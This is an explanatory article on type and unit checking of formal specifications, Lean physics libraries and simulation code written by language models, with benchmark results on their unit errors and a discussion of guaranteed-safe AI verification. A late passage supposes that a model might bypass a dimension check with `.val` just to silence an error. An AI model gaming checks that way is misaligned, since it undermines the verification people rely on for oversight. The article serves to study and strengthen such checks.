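# Type and Unit Checking of AI-Written Formal Specifications and World Models

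## What are types, units and world models, and what is being checked?

Type checking and unit checking are automatic tests for mistakes in formal text, which is text in a language whose rules are exact enough for a machine to apply. A type checker tests whether each operation is applied to the kinds of values it accepts, so it rejects an expression that adds a number to a word. A unit checker does the same for physical quantities and rejects an expression that adds a length to a force. Programmers have relied on type checkers for decades, and engineers have long checked units by hand. Both tests can now also be used on the formal specifications, simulation code and formalized physics that large language models write. Mistakes in this output often look plausible to a human reader, and a machine can catch some of them before anyone works on a proof.

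That matters most when people intend to base a safety claim on the proof. One line of AI safety research proposes doing this and expects AI systems to write much of the formal text.

### The guaranteed-safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of approaches with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how a system and its surroundings behave. A *safety specification* states formally which behaviours of the world model are acceptable. A *verifier* proves, or bounds the probability, that the system meets the specification within the world model. Suppose a delivery drone must stay under 400 feet. The world model contains equations that link motor commands, weight and wind to altitude. The safety specification is an inequality that limits altitude, and the verifier tries to show that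 the drone's controller satisfies it in every wind the model allows. The paper argues that testing alone cannot give that assurance, because testers may miss a serious failure.

They expect AI to write much of the world model and the specification. Engineers can model an aircraft controller by hand, but a system that deals with human users or a whole economy may be too complex for that. One alternative is to have language models write probabilistic programs, which describe processes that involve chance. The paper rates world models from 0 to 5 and places such programs at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how far people audit them. Level 3 requires a full audit by domain experts, and level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law. The scale for specifications runs to 7. At level 5, an AI synthesises the specification in parts, and humans audit all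 of them.

Dalrymple and colleagues also foresee language models translating the mathematical and computer science literature into formal statements to train better provers. They would judge the translations indirectly, counting one as correct if the prover proves the formal statement and the statement helps to prove others as its informal counterpart does. The second condition matters more, because a mistranslation can easily be a true theorem about something else.

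### Why a valid proof may give no safety

Any guarantee of this sort holds only relative to the specification and the model. If someone writes the drone's 400-foot limit as `altitude ≤ 400` and the model computes altitude in metres, the verifier can certify a controller that climbs to 1,312 feet. If the limit is right but the model leaves out updraughts, the proof is still valid, but a strong updraught may carry the drone above the limit.

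Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how errors in the world model affect a safety guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that a policy is safe in the model for n steps, then the policy is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, this lower bound is about 37%. Errors in the specification may do more damage than their size suggests, because a measurable proxy for "harm" can track harm well in ordinary conditions but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against the proxy.

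One objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. The authors reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. That seems fair, but explicit assumptions help only if somebody reads them, and AI writes formal text much faster than people can read it.

The supply of proofs is growing quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann expected that as verification became automatic, the difficulty would shift to knowing whether the properties someone proved are the ones they cared about. *Toward Safe LLM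 Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that translations from ordinary into formal language score high on syntax but low on meaning, so verification built on them risks false assurance. Verification also needs evidence that the model matches reality. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists correspondence between the verified model and the implemented system as one mark of good formal evidence.

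### ARIA's programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59m into a programme of this kind. According to the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the aim is to have fleets of AI agents model and verify critical systems. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, planned to fund specialised AI to do this. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he says he dropped that plan because he had come to expect that general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The £18m set aside for it went to an open-source toolkit instead.

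His successor, Nora Ammann, published a new programme thesis in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she calls for tools that let humans and AI write world models and specifications together, and a database that can require a proof before accepting an addition. She argues that as machines take over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which humans must audit carefully. Some teams listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* are tasked with defining languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates, for humans to use first and AI systems later.

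The first applications are in cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22m. ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), argues that people can use AI to work faster without trusting it, because a small program can check a proof regardless of who or what found it. It also acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and that a threat model may omit real attacks. An independent red team therefore spends one week of each eight-week cycle trying to break what the builders have verified.

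Type and unit checks cost almost nothing and can run on every draft, while a red team is expensive and starts late. But the checks can detect only a much narrower range of errors than a red team can.

### Types, dimensions and units

Lean is a *proof assistant*: software in which people or programs write definitions, statements and proofs formally, and which checks them mechanically. Isabelle is another. A *type* in Lean is a kind of mathematical object, and an object of that kind is a *term* of the type. A colon separates the term from its type:

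```
def count : Nat := 3
def label : String := "probe"
```

*Type checking* is the automatic test that every expression consists of parts of the kinds its operations accept:

```
def total : Nat := count + 1       -- accepted
def wrong : Nat := count + label   -- rejected: a number plus a text
```

A *dimension* is the kind of a physical quantity, such as length or force, whatever unit somebody measures it in. Every mechanical quantity has a dimension composed of mass, length and time:

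```
force  = mass × length  / time²
energy = mass × length² / time²
```

A formula has *dimensional homogeneity* if all the terms it adds, compares or equates have the same dimension. A formula that adds a force to an energy lacks it. Dimensional homogeneity is necessary but not sufficient for a formula to make sense. For example, torque and energy have the same dimension, but their sum isn't useful.

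A *unit* is a reference amount of a dimension, such as the metre or the mile:

```
1 mile + 1 metre = 1610.344 metres
1 mile + 1 metre ≠ 2 metres
```

A checker that tracks dimensions rejects the drone's faulty limit, `altitude ≤ 400`, because the inequality compares a length with a bare number. Once the author has declared the 400 to be a length, the checker must also track units to distinguish feet from metres.

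*Autoformalization* is machine translation of ordinary-language statements into a formal language:

```
The square of every even number is even.
∀ n : ℕ, Even n → Even (n ^ 2)
```

The formula means "for every natural number n, if n is even, then n² is even". `Even` comes from Mathlib, the community mathematics library for Lean. Its physics counterpart is Physlib, which grew out of PhysLean and Lean-QuantumInfo. A formal text is *faithful* if it means what its author or source intended, as this one does. If a language model had written `Even (n * 2)` at the end instead, the line would still *compile*, meaning that Lean's tools, including its type checker, would accept it. It would also be true and easy to prove, but it would be a different theorem. With `Odd (n ^ 2)` at the end, the line would also compile, although it would be false.

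### How Lean separates a statement from its proof

According to Lean's language reference, Lean processes a file in stages. The parser turns characters into a syntax tree. Macro expansion replaces convenient notation with more basic syntax. Elaboration then translates the result into a much simpler core language. Finally, a small trusted program, the *kernel*, checks that the output obeys the rules of Lean's type theory.

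In that theory a proposition is itself a type, and a proof of the proposition is a term of that type. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026), explain the consequence: to check a proof, Lean checks that a term has the type it should have. So there are two separate judgements to make about a theorem:

```
(∀ n : ℕ, Even n → Even (n ^ 2)) : Prop    -- this is a well-formed statement
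h : ∀ n : ℕ, Even n → Even (n ^ 2)         -- h is a proof of it
```

Lean accepts the false version with `Odd` as a well-formed statement, but nobody can supply an `h` for it. Lean also lets an author write `sorry` in place of a proof. It then checks the statement, issues a warning and leaves the proof open. When someone reports that a language model's formal statements compile, they usually mean only that the statements are well formed.

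This arrangement is very robust for proofs. ammkrn's *Type Checking in Lean 4* notes that an arbitrarily complicated program can produce a proof without the user having to trust that program, because it must output the proof in the kernel's language. Strictly, this holds only for proofs that the user exports to a separate checker; otherwise, the user must also place some trust in the parser and the elaborator. Krippendorf and colleagues accept an AI's proof if it compiles, proves the intended statement, leaves no obligation open and uses only the accepted axioms. A machine can confirm all of these except whether the statement is the intended one.

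### Three questions about a formal result

Krippendorf and colleagues work through a small example from mechanics. They define a particle as a bundle of a mass, a velocity and a proof that the mass is positive, so that Lean refuses to construct a particle without positive mass. They define its kinetic energy as ½mv² and prove that this energy is never negative. Three questions about the result then need separate answers:

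1. Does the proof establish the formal statement?
2. Does the formal statement faithfully express the intended physics?
3. Are the assumptions appropriate for the real system?

A machine can settle only the first. The others need scientific judgement, supported by documentation, comparison with established results and, where relevant, experiment.

Suppose a language model types v⁴ instead of v² in the example. The new formula compiles because the published definition treats mass and velocity as plain real numbers. The theorem still holds, since a positive mass times an even power of a real number is never negative. Lean would therefore accept a proof about a quantity that is not an energy. Even the correct formula can be applied where its assumptions fail. For a particle at nine-tenths of the speed of light, ½mv² gives less than a third of the true kinetic energy.

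The same division helps explain why Krippendorf and colleagues judge current AI systems weaker at choosing definitions than at writing proofs. A model writing a proof can use the error messages to revise it until the kernel accepts it, but it gets no such feedback on whether a definition has the intended meaning.

### The order of the filters

An AI-written artifact can pass through five filters, from the cheapest to the most demanding. The kinetic-energy example supplies an error for each.

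| Filter | What it tests | An error it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Whether the text follows the grammar of the language | `1 / 2 * p.mass * p.velocity ^`, which lacks an exponent |
| Type check | Whether each operation receives objects of a kind it accepts | `1 / 2 * p.mass * p`, which multiplies a number by a whole particle |
| Unit check | Whether dimensions, and in some tools units, agree | `1 / 2 * p.mass * p.velocity ^ 4` as an energy |
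| Tests of meaning | Whether the definition gives known results in known cases | `p.mass * p.velocity ^ 2`, which gives 18 instead of 9 for a mass of 2 and a speed of 3 |
| Verification | Whether the claim follows from the definitions and assumptions | "No particle has an energy above 100", which is false in this model |

The filters are ordered by what each one needs besides the text. A parser and a type checker need only the rules of the language and the existing definitions. A unit checker also needs somebody to declare the dimension of every quantity, and a wrong declaration can let a wrong formula through. Tests of meaning need answers from outside the artifact, such as a textbook value, a symmetry or a limiting case, and verification needs a complete claim to prove. The table has no row for whether the assumptions fit the real system, because no operation on the text alone can test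 that.

Real projects sometimes combine the filters or skip one. Some Lean libraries build the dimension into a quantity's type, so the unit check is part of the type check. But Lean does not require units or tests of meaning before it checks a proof, so the energy formula with v⁴ can pass the type checker and end up in a certified theorem.

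## What unit and type errors do language models make in simulation code?

Simulation code is an executable world model. A computer runs it to calculate how a chemical reactor, a water network or a block of metal behaves over time. Several research groups have asked language models to write such code and counted the mistakes. The language used largely determines how many of these mistakes a machine could catch. Modelica, an equation-based language that engineers use to simulate physical systems, lets an author attach a unit to each variable. LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms, reads numbers without units and interprets them in the unit system selected in the script.

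### How Modelica attaches units to variables

A Modelica variable of type `Real` holds a real number and can carry attributes. According to a library guide from Altair, `quantity` names the physical quantity, `unit` is the unit in which the equations are correct, and `displayUnit` is the default unit for entering and reading values:

```
Real h(quantity = "Length", unit = "m", displayUnit = "ft");
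```

The equations treat `h` as a number of metres even if the user enters it in feet. The `quantity` attribute distinguishes quantities that share a unit, such as torque and energy. Modelica's standard library has types, such as `Length`, with these attributes already set. A variable declared as a plain `Real` has no unit unless a tool can infer one from the equations.

*Unit Expressions*, a chapter of the Modelica language specification, defines how to write a unit, for example "kg.m/s2", or "1" for a dimensionless quantity. According to *Implicit Unit Conversion in Modelica* (Tidefelt and Lambert, 2025), that syntax is the only part of unit handling that the language has formalized. Checking is left to each tool, and the tools tend to warn about a mismatch rather than reject the model. In Technia's *Using units in your Dymola models*, an engineer declares an area as a length, and the commercial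 tool Dymola logs the mismatch as a warning. The open-source tool OpenModelica has been more lenient. In the forum thread *Trying (and failing) to produce unit errors*, a user of the old version 1.9.1 deliberately wrote Ohm's law as `i_R = V * R` instead of `V / R` and got no message. Unit checking was off by default, and switching it on produced only a warning. Simulink, a widely used tool outside the Modelica family, lets engineers choose between "warning" and "none" for unit inconsistencies, according to MathWorks' *Units inconsistency messages*.

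A language model's output can therefore count as a success even when the tool has detected a unit mismatch in it, if testers check only whether the simulation ran.

Numbers written directly into an equation are a further difficulty, because Modelica has no syntax for giving them units. An object dropped from height h reaches the speed √(2gh). A contributor to the issue tracker of OpenModelica considered what happens if the author forgets the square root:

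```
v = 2*g*h;     // m/s on the left, m²/s² on the right
```

A checker that lets the 2 in `v = 2*g*h` have any unit can give it the unit s/m and accept the equation. *Improved Unit Inference and Checking in Modelica* (Olsson, 2025) uses a stricter rule: a number inside a product is dimensionless, while a number standing alone takes whatever unit its context requires. This rule rejects the equation, but it accepts the drone's faulty limit, `altitude <= 400`, because it treats the 400 as 400 metres. Modelica authors use lone numbers so widely that a rule rejecting them would also reject many correct models.

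Human experts make unit errors too. Olsson's checker reported errors in 67 of the 6,299 classes in version 4.0.0 of the standard library, although one error can appear in several classes and the Modelica community has not yet agreed on the rules. In a motor model from the library, a resistance of 250 ohms appears as the bare number `250` in one formula and its reciprocal as `0.004` in another. The checker treated both as dimensionless and wrongly inferred that a damping constant, which is a pure number, had the unit of electrical conductance.

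### Errors in chemical reactor models

Rupprecht, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Model*, asked language models to write Modelica models of chemical tank reactors. Each of 26 prompts described a reactor and gave its parameters in randomly varied units, many of which the model had to convert to SI units. The researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with a version of it that they had fine-tuned on 790 synthetic examples, and with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They read every answer and counted errors in eight classes:

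| Error class | What it covers | Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned Llama | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit conversion | A value converted wrongly to SI units | 112 | 41 | 50 |
| Declaration syntax | A declaration that breaks Modelica's rules | 89 | 0 | 27 |
| Incorrect value | A value miscopied or invented | 0 | 17 | 1 |
| Undefined variable | An equation uses a variable that no line declares | 4 | 29 | 0 |
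| Incorrect equation | Wrong physics, or physics that contradicts the prompt | 112 | 39 | 42 |
| Structural error | The equations cannot determine all the unknowns | 6 | 14 | 2 |
| Unit conflict | An equation mixes units, such as joules and calories | 14 | 0 | 63 |
| General syntax | Other mistakes that prevent compilation | 56 | 15 | 4 |

Conversion errors and unit conflicts make up 113 of GPT-4o's 189 errors, or 60%. For the original Llama model the share is 32%, mainly because it made so many other errors. GPT-4o usually wrote conversion factors into the code, which is good practice, but it applied them inconsistently, so some equations mixed converted and unconverted quantities.

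The two kinds of unit error differ in how easily a machine can find them. Suppose a prompt gives a reaction's activation energy as 10 kcal/mol, which is 41,840 J/mol, and the rest of the model uses joules. Here are two ways to get it wrong:

```
parameter Real Ea(unit = "kcal/mol") = 10;   // conflict with the joules elsewhere
parameter Real Ea(unit = "J/mol")    = 10;   // units agree, value is wrong
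```

A tool that compares units and recognises the calorie can report the first line as soon as an equation combines `Ea` with a quantity in joules. A tool that compares only dimensions will miss the error because both units measure energy per amount of substance. With the second line, all the units in the model agree, so no unit checker can detect the error, even though the usual rate formula then gives a reaction more than a million times too fast at 350 kelvin.

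In practice, even the conflicts would mostly have gone unreported. Rupprecht and colleagues note that GPT-4o and the original Llama model declared most quantities as plain `Real`, which leaves Dymola's unit check without units to compare. The fine-tuned model consistently used types such as `Concentration` and produced no unit conflicts. Its 41 remaining unit errors were all wrong conversions, which no declared type exposes. Olsson proposes a standard conversion function that names both units and the factor, so that a tool can check the factor. This would suit GPT-4o's code, which often writes out conversion factors.

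Four further prompts went beyond the fine-tuning data. On these, GPT-4o made 18 errors, six of them involving units, compared with 32 for the fine-tuned Llama model and 96 for the original. One prompt deliberately left out necessary parameter values. Both Llama models invented them, while GPT-4o invented one and left another undefined. Leaving a value undefined is safer because a tool can detect it.

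These tests are small and use models that their makers replaced long ago. The counts are useful mainly for showing which kinds of error models make, and are weak evidence of how often current models make them.

### From code that loads to code that behaves correctly

Rupprecht and colleagues counted errors by hand. Xiang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ModiGen*, instead put generated code through four successive tests and recorded how much survived each one. Their benchmark has 126 Modelica components, mostly from published libraries, in fields such as control and electrical engineering. The percentages are averages for a single attempt:

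| Test | What it detects | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | Syntax errors | 95.6% | 88.4% | 61.1% |
| Consistency | Wrong types, missing components, too many or too few equations | 50.2% | 44.4% | 20.6% |
| Simulation | Equations that the solver cannot start or solve | 27.4% | 26.3% | 10.1% |
| Function | Output that differs from a reference simulation | 24.4% | 23.6% | 6.1% |

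For all three models the consistency test removes more components than any other. A typical failure there is a component or parameter that the model has made up. Another example from the paper concerns a first-order process, for which a language model wrote:

```
equation
  y + tau*der(y) = mu*u;
  y = y_start;             // belongs under "initial equation"
```

The second line should set the starting value of `y`, but in this position it fixes `y` for the whole simulation. Its types and units are correct. OpenModelica rejected the component because it had two equations for one unknown, and the language model could use that message to correct it. This kind of feedback, together with retrieved library documentation, raised GPT-4o's final score from 24.4% to 36.9%.

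About nine in ten of the GPT-4o components that simulated successfully also behaved correctly. This is encouraging, though a model has few opportunities to combine incompatible assumptions in a single component. The test for correct behavior also uses the same threshold, an average deviation below 0.0316, whatever the output measures. That threshold is extremely strict for a pressure in pascals and loose for a current in a microchip, so two people reviewed the components that passed.

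Units probably had little effect on the earlier test results. Xiang and colleagues don't list unit mismatches among the failures of the consistency test, and OpenModelica logs such mismatches as warnings. The sample of training data from Xiang and colleagues declares a resistor's value as `Real R = 1 "Resistance in Ohms"`, which puts the unit in the description, where a unit checker can't read it.

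The results are much worse when the parts have to work together. *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (Stürmer, Knack and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models a neutral description of a fluid system and asked for functions that turn it into simulation code. The code was for either Modelica or WNTR, a Python library for water networks. Each has its own unit conventions, so the task includes unit conversion. The study then compared the simulated pressures and flows with those of a correct model. "Fidelity" is the share of components whose output had an average error of at most 5% of the reference signal's range.

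The strongest model in the study, Kimi-K2.5, achieved these averages when the researchers tried it alone and inside a coding agent:

| Setting | Modelica functions that run | Modelica fidelity | WNTR functions that run | WNTR fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, with the library's source code | 87% | 0% | 83% | 12.5% |
| Coding agent | 69% | 0% | 89% | 13.1% |
| Coding agent that retries until the code runs | 92% | 0% | 94% | 37.5% |

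The retrying agent produced complete Modelica models that compiled and simulated, but none of their components behaved correctly. Stürmer and colleagues report that agents repaired missing brackets, wrong imports and mismatched argument names, but did not fix wrong unit conversions or wrong choices of component. This is to be expected, since the agent's only feedback was whether the code ran. The study doesn't count unit errors separately, so we can't tell how many of the failures they caused. It also used only four Modelica systems and three water networks, and the 37.5% varied widely between runs.

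The ten models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All of them now have successors, but they are far newer than the models in the two earlier studies. Getting Python code to run was no longer their main obstacle.

### Bare numbers in LAMMPS

A LAMMPS script contains a `units` command that determines what every number in it means. As LAMMPS's *units command* specifies, the style `real` measures time in femtoseconds, and `metal` measures it in picoseconds, which are a thousand times longer. The same two lines can therefore describe very different simulations:

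```
units real              units metal
timestep 1.0            timestep 1.0
run 500000              run 500000

step:  1 femtosecond    step:  1 picosecond
total: 500 picoseconds  total: 500 nanoseconds
```

Both scripts are valid. The left-hand one is sensible because LAMMPS's *timestep command* lists the default step as 1.0 under `real` and 0.001 under `metal`, both one femtosecond. In the right-hand script, each step lasts longer than a typical vibration of an atom in a metal, so the calculated motion has no physical meaning. A type checker can't catch this error because it can confirm only that `timestep` received a number.

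Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, tested eight models on three tasks in this language. The tasks were to hold an aluminium crystal at room temperature and pressure, to heat nickel steadily until it melts, and to fire a niobium projectile at a niobium target at 2 km/s. Each model wrote ten scripts per task. The researchers built a parser that checks commands and the types of their arguments, ran each script for ten steps, and compared its settings with a checklist of physical requirements.

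| Task | Passed the parser | Ran for ten steps | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium at rest | 76 of 80 | 67 of 80 | 58 of 80 |
| Melting nickel | 69 of 80 | 57 of 80 | 23 of 80 |
| Niobium impact | 48 of 80 | 13 of 80 | 1 of 80 |

The middle column includes scripts that ran only after the researchers replaced the forces between atoms with a dummy setting. Choosing the wrong variant of the force model was the most common error overall.

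Newer models did better, though not on niobium, the hardest task. Of the scripts from five models released in 2024 and 2025, 74% passed the parser and 27% were fully correct. For GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, all from spring 2026, the figures were 91% and 46%, but an automated checklist, not an expert, judged whether their scripts were correct. Opus 4.7 got all 20 of its aluminium and nickel scripts right but none of its ten niobium scripts. The only correct niobium script came from the older GPT-5.

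The impact task is hard because several conversions have to agree. The prompt gives the speed in kilometres per second, the gap between projectile and target in nanometres, and the size of both bodies as a number of crystal cells. Under `metal` units, LAMMPS expects ångströms and picoseconds. The model must also know the width of a niobium cell, about 3.3 ångströms, which the prompt omits:

```
speed:       2 km/s    = 20 ångströms per picosecond
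gap:         1.5 nm    = 15 ångströms, or about 4.5 cells
projectile:  20 cells  = 66 ångströms
target:      40 cells  = 132 ångströms
```

Models frequently wrote the speed as 2000, apparently using metres per second. LAMMPS interprets that as 200 km/s, a hundred times too fast. Lengths are even riskier because a script can define a region in ångströms or in cells. If the model correctly converts the gap to 15 ångströms but the region is defined in cells, the gap becomes about 50 ångströms wide and everything beyond it is misplaced. Holbrook and colleagues found that models often handled each conversion correctly but failed to keep all of them consistent.

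The instructions may have made the problem worse. They prohibited assuming any values beyond the description, but none of the three descriptions gives the width of a crystal cell. Some models used 1 ångström as a placeholder, which is not the right width for any metal.

The researchers also let two Claude models work as agents, with the parser and the ten-step run as a tool and a guide to common mistakes. Five of the six resulting scripts were correct, including Opus 4.7's script for the niobium impact. This is a large improvement on none out of ten, but each task was attempted only once. The first drafts already passed most of the checks, so the guide and the agents' longer deliberation may have helped more than the error messages did. The sixth script, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, multiplied the dimensions of the simulation box by the cell width one extra time, which made the system 3.3 times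 too large in each direction. The script passed every automated check, and an expert later found the error.

### What a unit check could have detected

Several of these errors escaped only because the language has no units or the author declared none. Others would survive any check of the code alone:

| Error | What can detect it |
|---|---|
| A LAMMPS command that does not exist | A parser |
| A variable that no line declares | A type checker |
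| A starting value written as a permanent equation | A count of equations and unknowns |
| Ohm's law written as `i_R = V * R` | A dimension check, if the variables have units |
| A box size multiplied by the cell width once too often | A dimension check, if the language had units |
| Joules added to calories | A check that compares units as well as dimensions |
| 10 kcal/mol entered as 10 J/mol | Comparison with the prompt, or a test of the result |
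| 2 km/s entered as 2000 under `metal` units | Comparison with the prompt, or a test of the result |

The last two errors both arose when the language model converted a quantity from the prompt without recording the original value and unit in the code. Tidefelt and Lambert propose an extension of Modelica that would let an author write `40'ft'` and have the tool convert the value to metres. A language model could then copy the quantity and its unit from the prompt, and a reviewer could easily compare the code with the prompt.

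Automatic unit conversion is risky if some numbers still lack units. In `1.0'cm' + 0.5 + 1.0'm'`, the 0.5 could mean centimetres or metres, depending on where the tool inserts the conversion. Tidefelt and Lambert propose that the tool trace where each conversion could affect a bare number and reject the model if the result is ambiguous. The check is deliberately conservative, so it also rejects some models whose meaning is clear to a human reader. The model's author can fix these by adding the missing unit.

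## How does a proof assistant check physical dimensions?

Lean has no built-in metre or force, but its types can contain ordinary data, such as a list of numbers, so a library author can make a quantity's dimension part of its type. A formula with mismatched dimensions then fails the type check, and finding the mistake doesn't require attempting a proof. Several people wrote libraries of this kind in 2025, and the Lean4PHYS library, built for a physics benchmark, has its own unit system. The libraries handle the arithmetic of dimensions in largely the same way, but they define a physical quantity differently, which affects the mistakes each can detect.

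Braking distance is a convenient test case. A car that brakes from speed v with constant deceleration a stops after the distance

```
d = v² / (2a)
```

The braking distance v²/(2a) is 12.1 m at a speed of 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and a deceleration of 8 m/s². A language model that formalizes this calculation might leave v unsquared, omit the 2, or enter the 50 as metres per second. Of these errors, a dimension check is certain to reject only the missing square.

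### Dimensions as lists of exponents

Three exponents, one each for length, time and mass, describe any mechanical dimension completely. Bobbin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Dimensional Analysis Using the Lean Theorem Prover*, define a dimension as a function that returns an exponent for each base dimension. Multiplying two quantities adds their exponents, dividing subtracts them, and squaring doubles them:

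```
             length   time   mass
v               1      −1      0
v²              2      −2      0
a               1      −2      0
v² / (2a)       1       0      0     a length
v / (2a)        0       1      0     a time
```

The 2 is a pure number with the exponents 0, 0 and 0, so it has no effect on the result.

Bobbin and colleagues prove in Lean that dimensions form an *Abelian group* under multiplication. The order and grouping of the factors make no difference, multiplying by the dimension of a pure number changes nothing, and every dimension has an inverse that cancels it, as 1/time cancels time. Each of these laws follows from the corresponding law for adding numbers. With them, a machine can reduce any product or quotient of dimensions to a list of exponents. Bobbin and colleagues use the laws to prove, for example, that the Reynolds number, a ratio engineers use to predict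 whether a flow will be turbulent, is dimensionless.

Addition leaves the exponents alone but needs them to agree. The library puts both rules into the types of the operations:

```
(*) : quantity of dimension d₁ → quantity of dimension d₂ → quantity of dimension d₁ * d₂
(+) : quantity of dimension d  → quantity of dimension d  → quantity of dimension d
```

Multiplication accepts quantities of any two dimensions and computes the dimension of the product. Addition requires both quantities to have the same dimension, so Lean rejects `v + a`, a velocity plus an acceleration, as soon as someone writes it.

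An earlier draft by Bobbin's group stored each quantity's dimension as ordinary data next to its number. It appeared in August 2025 in *physical units*, a public discussion among Lean users (Walck, Tooby-Smith and colleagues, 2025). In that version, Lean accepted even "velocity + time = force" as a statement. Nobody could have proved the equation homogeneous, but Lean didn't require a proof. The group had already tried putting dimensions in types and given up, because equations as simple as v = x/t produced type errors. The group's September paper does put the dimension in the type, and handles those errors with a method that Tao and others had worked out in the meantime. This is a big improvement for AI-written text, because a dimensionally wrong formula now fails without anybody asking for a proof of homogeneity.

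### Tao's scalars and the need for casts

In July 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao posted a library he wrote for fun. Its documentation, *Analysis.Misc.UnitsSystem*, describes a separate type `Scalar d` for every dimension d. A term of this type stores one real number, the quantity's value in a standard system such as SI. To express a quantity in another unit, the library divides the quantity's stored number by the unit's. Tao wanted to let people work in one unit system and keep every manipulation dimensionally consistent.

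The difficulty is that Lean may treat two equal dimensions as different types. Lean compares types by computing them. Mass times speed and momentum both come out as length 1, time −1, mass 1, so Lean accepts one where it expects the other. In a general theorem about two unspecified dimensions d₁ and d₂, however, Lean has no numbers to compute with:

```
q₁ * q₂ : Scalar (d₁ + d₂)
q₂ * q₁ : Scalar (d₂ + d₁)
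```

Tao writes the group operation as addition because multiplying quantities adds their exponents. It is easy to prove that d₁ + d₂ equals d₂ + d₁, but the type checker does not search for such proofs. Lean therefore treats quantities of dimension d₁ + d₂ and quantities of dimension d₂ + d₁ as having different types, and a plain equation between q₁ * q₂ and q₂ * q₁ is a type error. Computer scientists call two expressions *definitionally* equal if computation alone shows that they are the same, and *propositionally* equal if showing this takes a proof.

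The remedy is a *cast*, an operation that moves a quantity from one type to another, given a proof that the two dimensions are equal. The stored number stays the same. Tao's cast, written `.cast`, runs a small proof program to find the proof, so the author usually doesn't have to supply one. Moreira-Rosa, an engineer who built on Tao's library, writes the cast as an arrow and gave an example with Einstein's formula:

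```
E = ↑(m * c²)    accepted: both sides are energies
E = ↑(m * c)     rejected: no proof exists that the dimensions are equal
```

A cast is therefore inconvenient but still safe. In the library of Bobbin and colleagues, even F = ma needs a cast. A likely reason is that the library's exponents have the same number type as the values, and its general theorems don't specify that type, so Lean again has nothing concrete to compute. Bobbin and colleagues report that their automatic proof program succeeded in every case they tested.

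Powers cause a similar problem. The dimension of vⁿ depends on n, but Lean's usual power notation does not allow the result's type to depend on the exponent. Tao writes `v**2` instead, and Bobbin and colleagues write `v.Pow 2`. A language model that writes the ordinary `v ^ 2` will get an error unrelated to physics, so an automatic count of dimensional mistakes would be wrong if it included all such rejections.

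### Physlib: a quantity as a function of the units

In Tao's design a dimension is a label, and the library's rules keep the labels consistent. Joseph Tooby-Smith, one of Physlib's developers, wanted the label to follow from what a dimension means. According to *Types, equations, dimensions and the Pi theorem* (Botta and Jansson, 2026), a quantity has a dimension if people can measure it in some system of units and the measured number changes predictably when they change the units. A sheet of paper may be 20 by 30 centimetres or 0.2 by 0.3 metres, but the ratio of its sides is 3/2 either way, so the ratio is dimensionless.

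Physlib, then still called PhysLean, adopted this idea in the summer of 2025. A quantity is a function that takes a choice of units and returns a value:

```
braking distance:   metre ↦ 12.1     centimetre ↦ 1206     kilometre ↦ 0.0121
```

The function must come with a proof that it scales correctly. If the units of length, time and mass become smaller by the factors L, T and M, a quantity with exponents p, q and r must become larger by the factor

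```
L^p · T^q · M^r
```

For a speed, the exponents are 1, −1 and 0. Changing from metres to centimetres sets L to 100, so 13.89 metres per second becomes 1,389 centimetres per second. Changing from seconds to minutes makes the unit of time 60 times larger, so T is 1/60 and the speed becomes 833 metres per minute.

Physlib's design makes some facts provable that other libraries have to assume. For example, in Physlib it is a theorem that the product of two quantities has the combined dimension, while in Tao's library this is true by definition. Tooby-Smith has proved similar theorems for derivatives and integrals. The design also works for vectors, which Tao's scalars do not cover directly.

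It can also expose a trick that defeats a purely type-based check. In Moreira-Rosa's library, the suffix `.val` extracts the bare number from a quantity. An author can therefore write

```
E.val = m.val * c.val
```

This equation has the same mistake as `E = ↑(m * c)`, but it compiles because it compares bare numbers. In the thread of Walck and colleagues, Moreira-Rosa replied that nobody should write physics with bare numbers when the library offers quantities. Tooby-Smith answered that Lean does not enforce this, so "a human has to do this". Physlib instead defines a property, `IsDimensionallyCorrect`, which a statement has if its validity does not depend on the choice of units. The equation above lacks this property, and the version with c squared has it, even though both use bare numbers. Moreira-Rosa later agreed that his own check would miss a function that multiplies a time by a length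 as bare numbers and labels the result as a mass. He also agreed that Tooby-Smith's definition was worth keeping for such cases.

Moreira-Rosa's reply is probably good enough for a careful human author. It is weaker for a language model, which may try whatever makes an error message go away, and adding `.val` removes a persistent cast error. A reviewer could easily find the places to check by searching the text for `.val`. Physlib's property can then settle whether a suspicious line is wrong, but this requires a proof. In September 2025, Tooby-Smith described such proofs as very cumbersome, although he soon added examples with one-line proofs.

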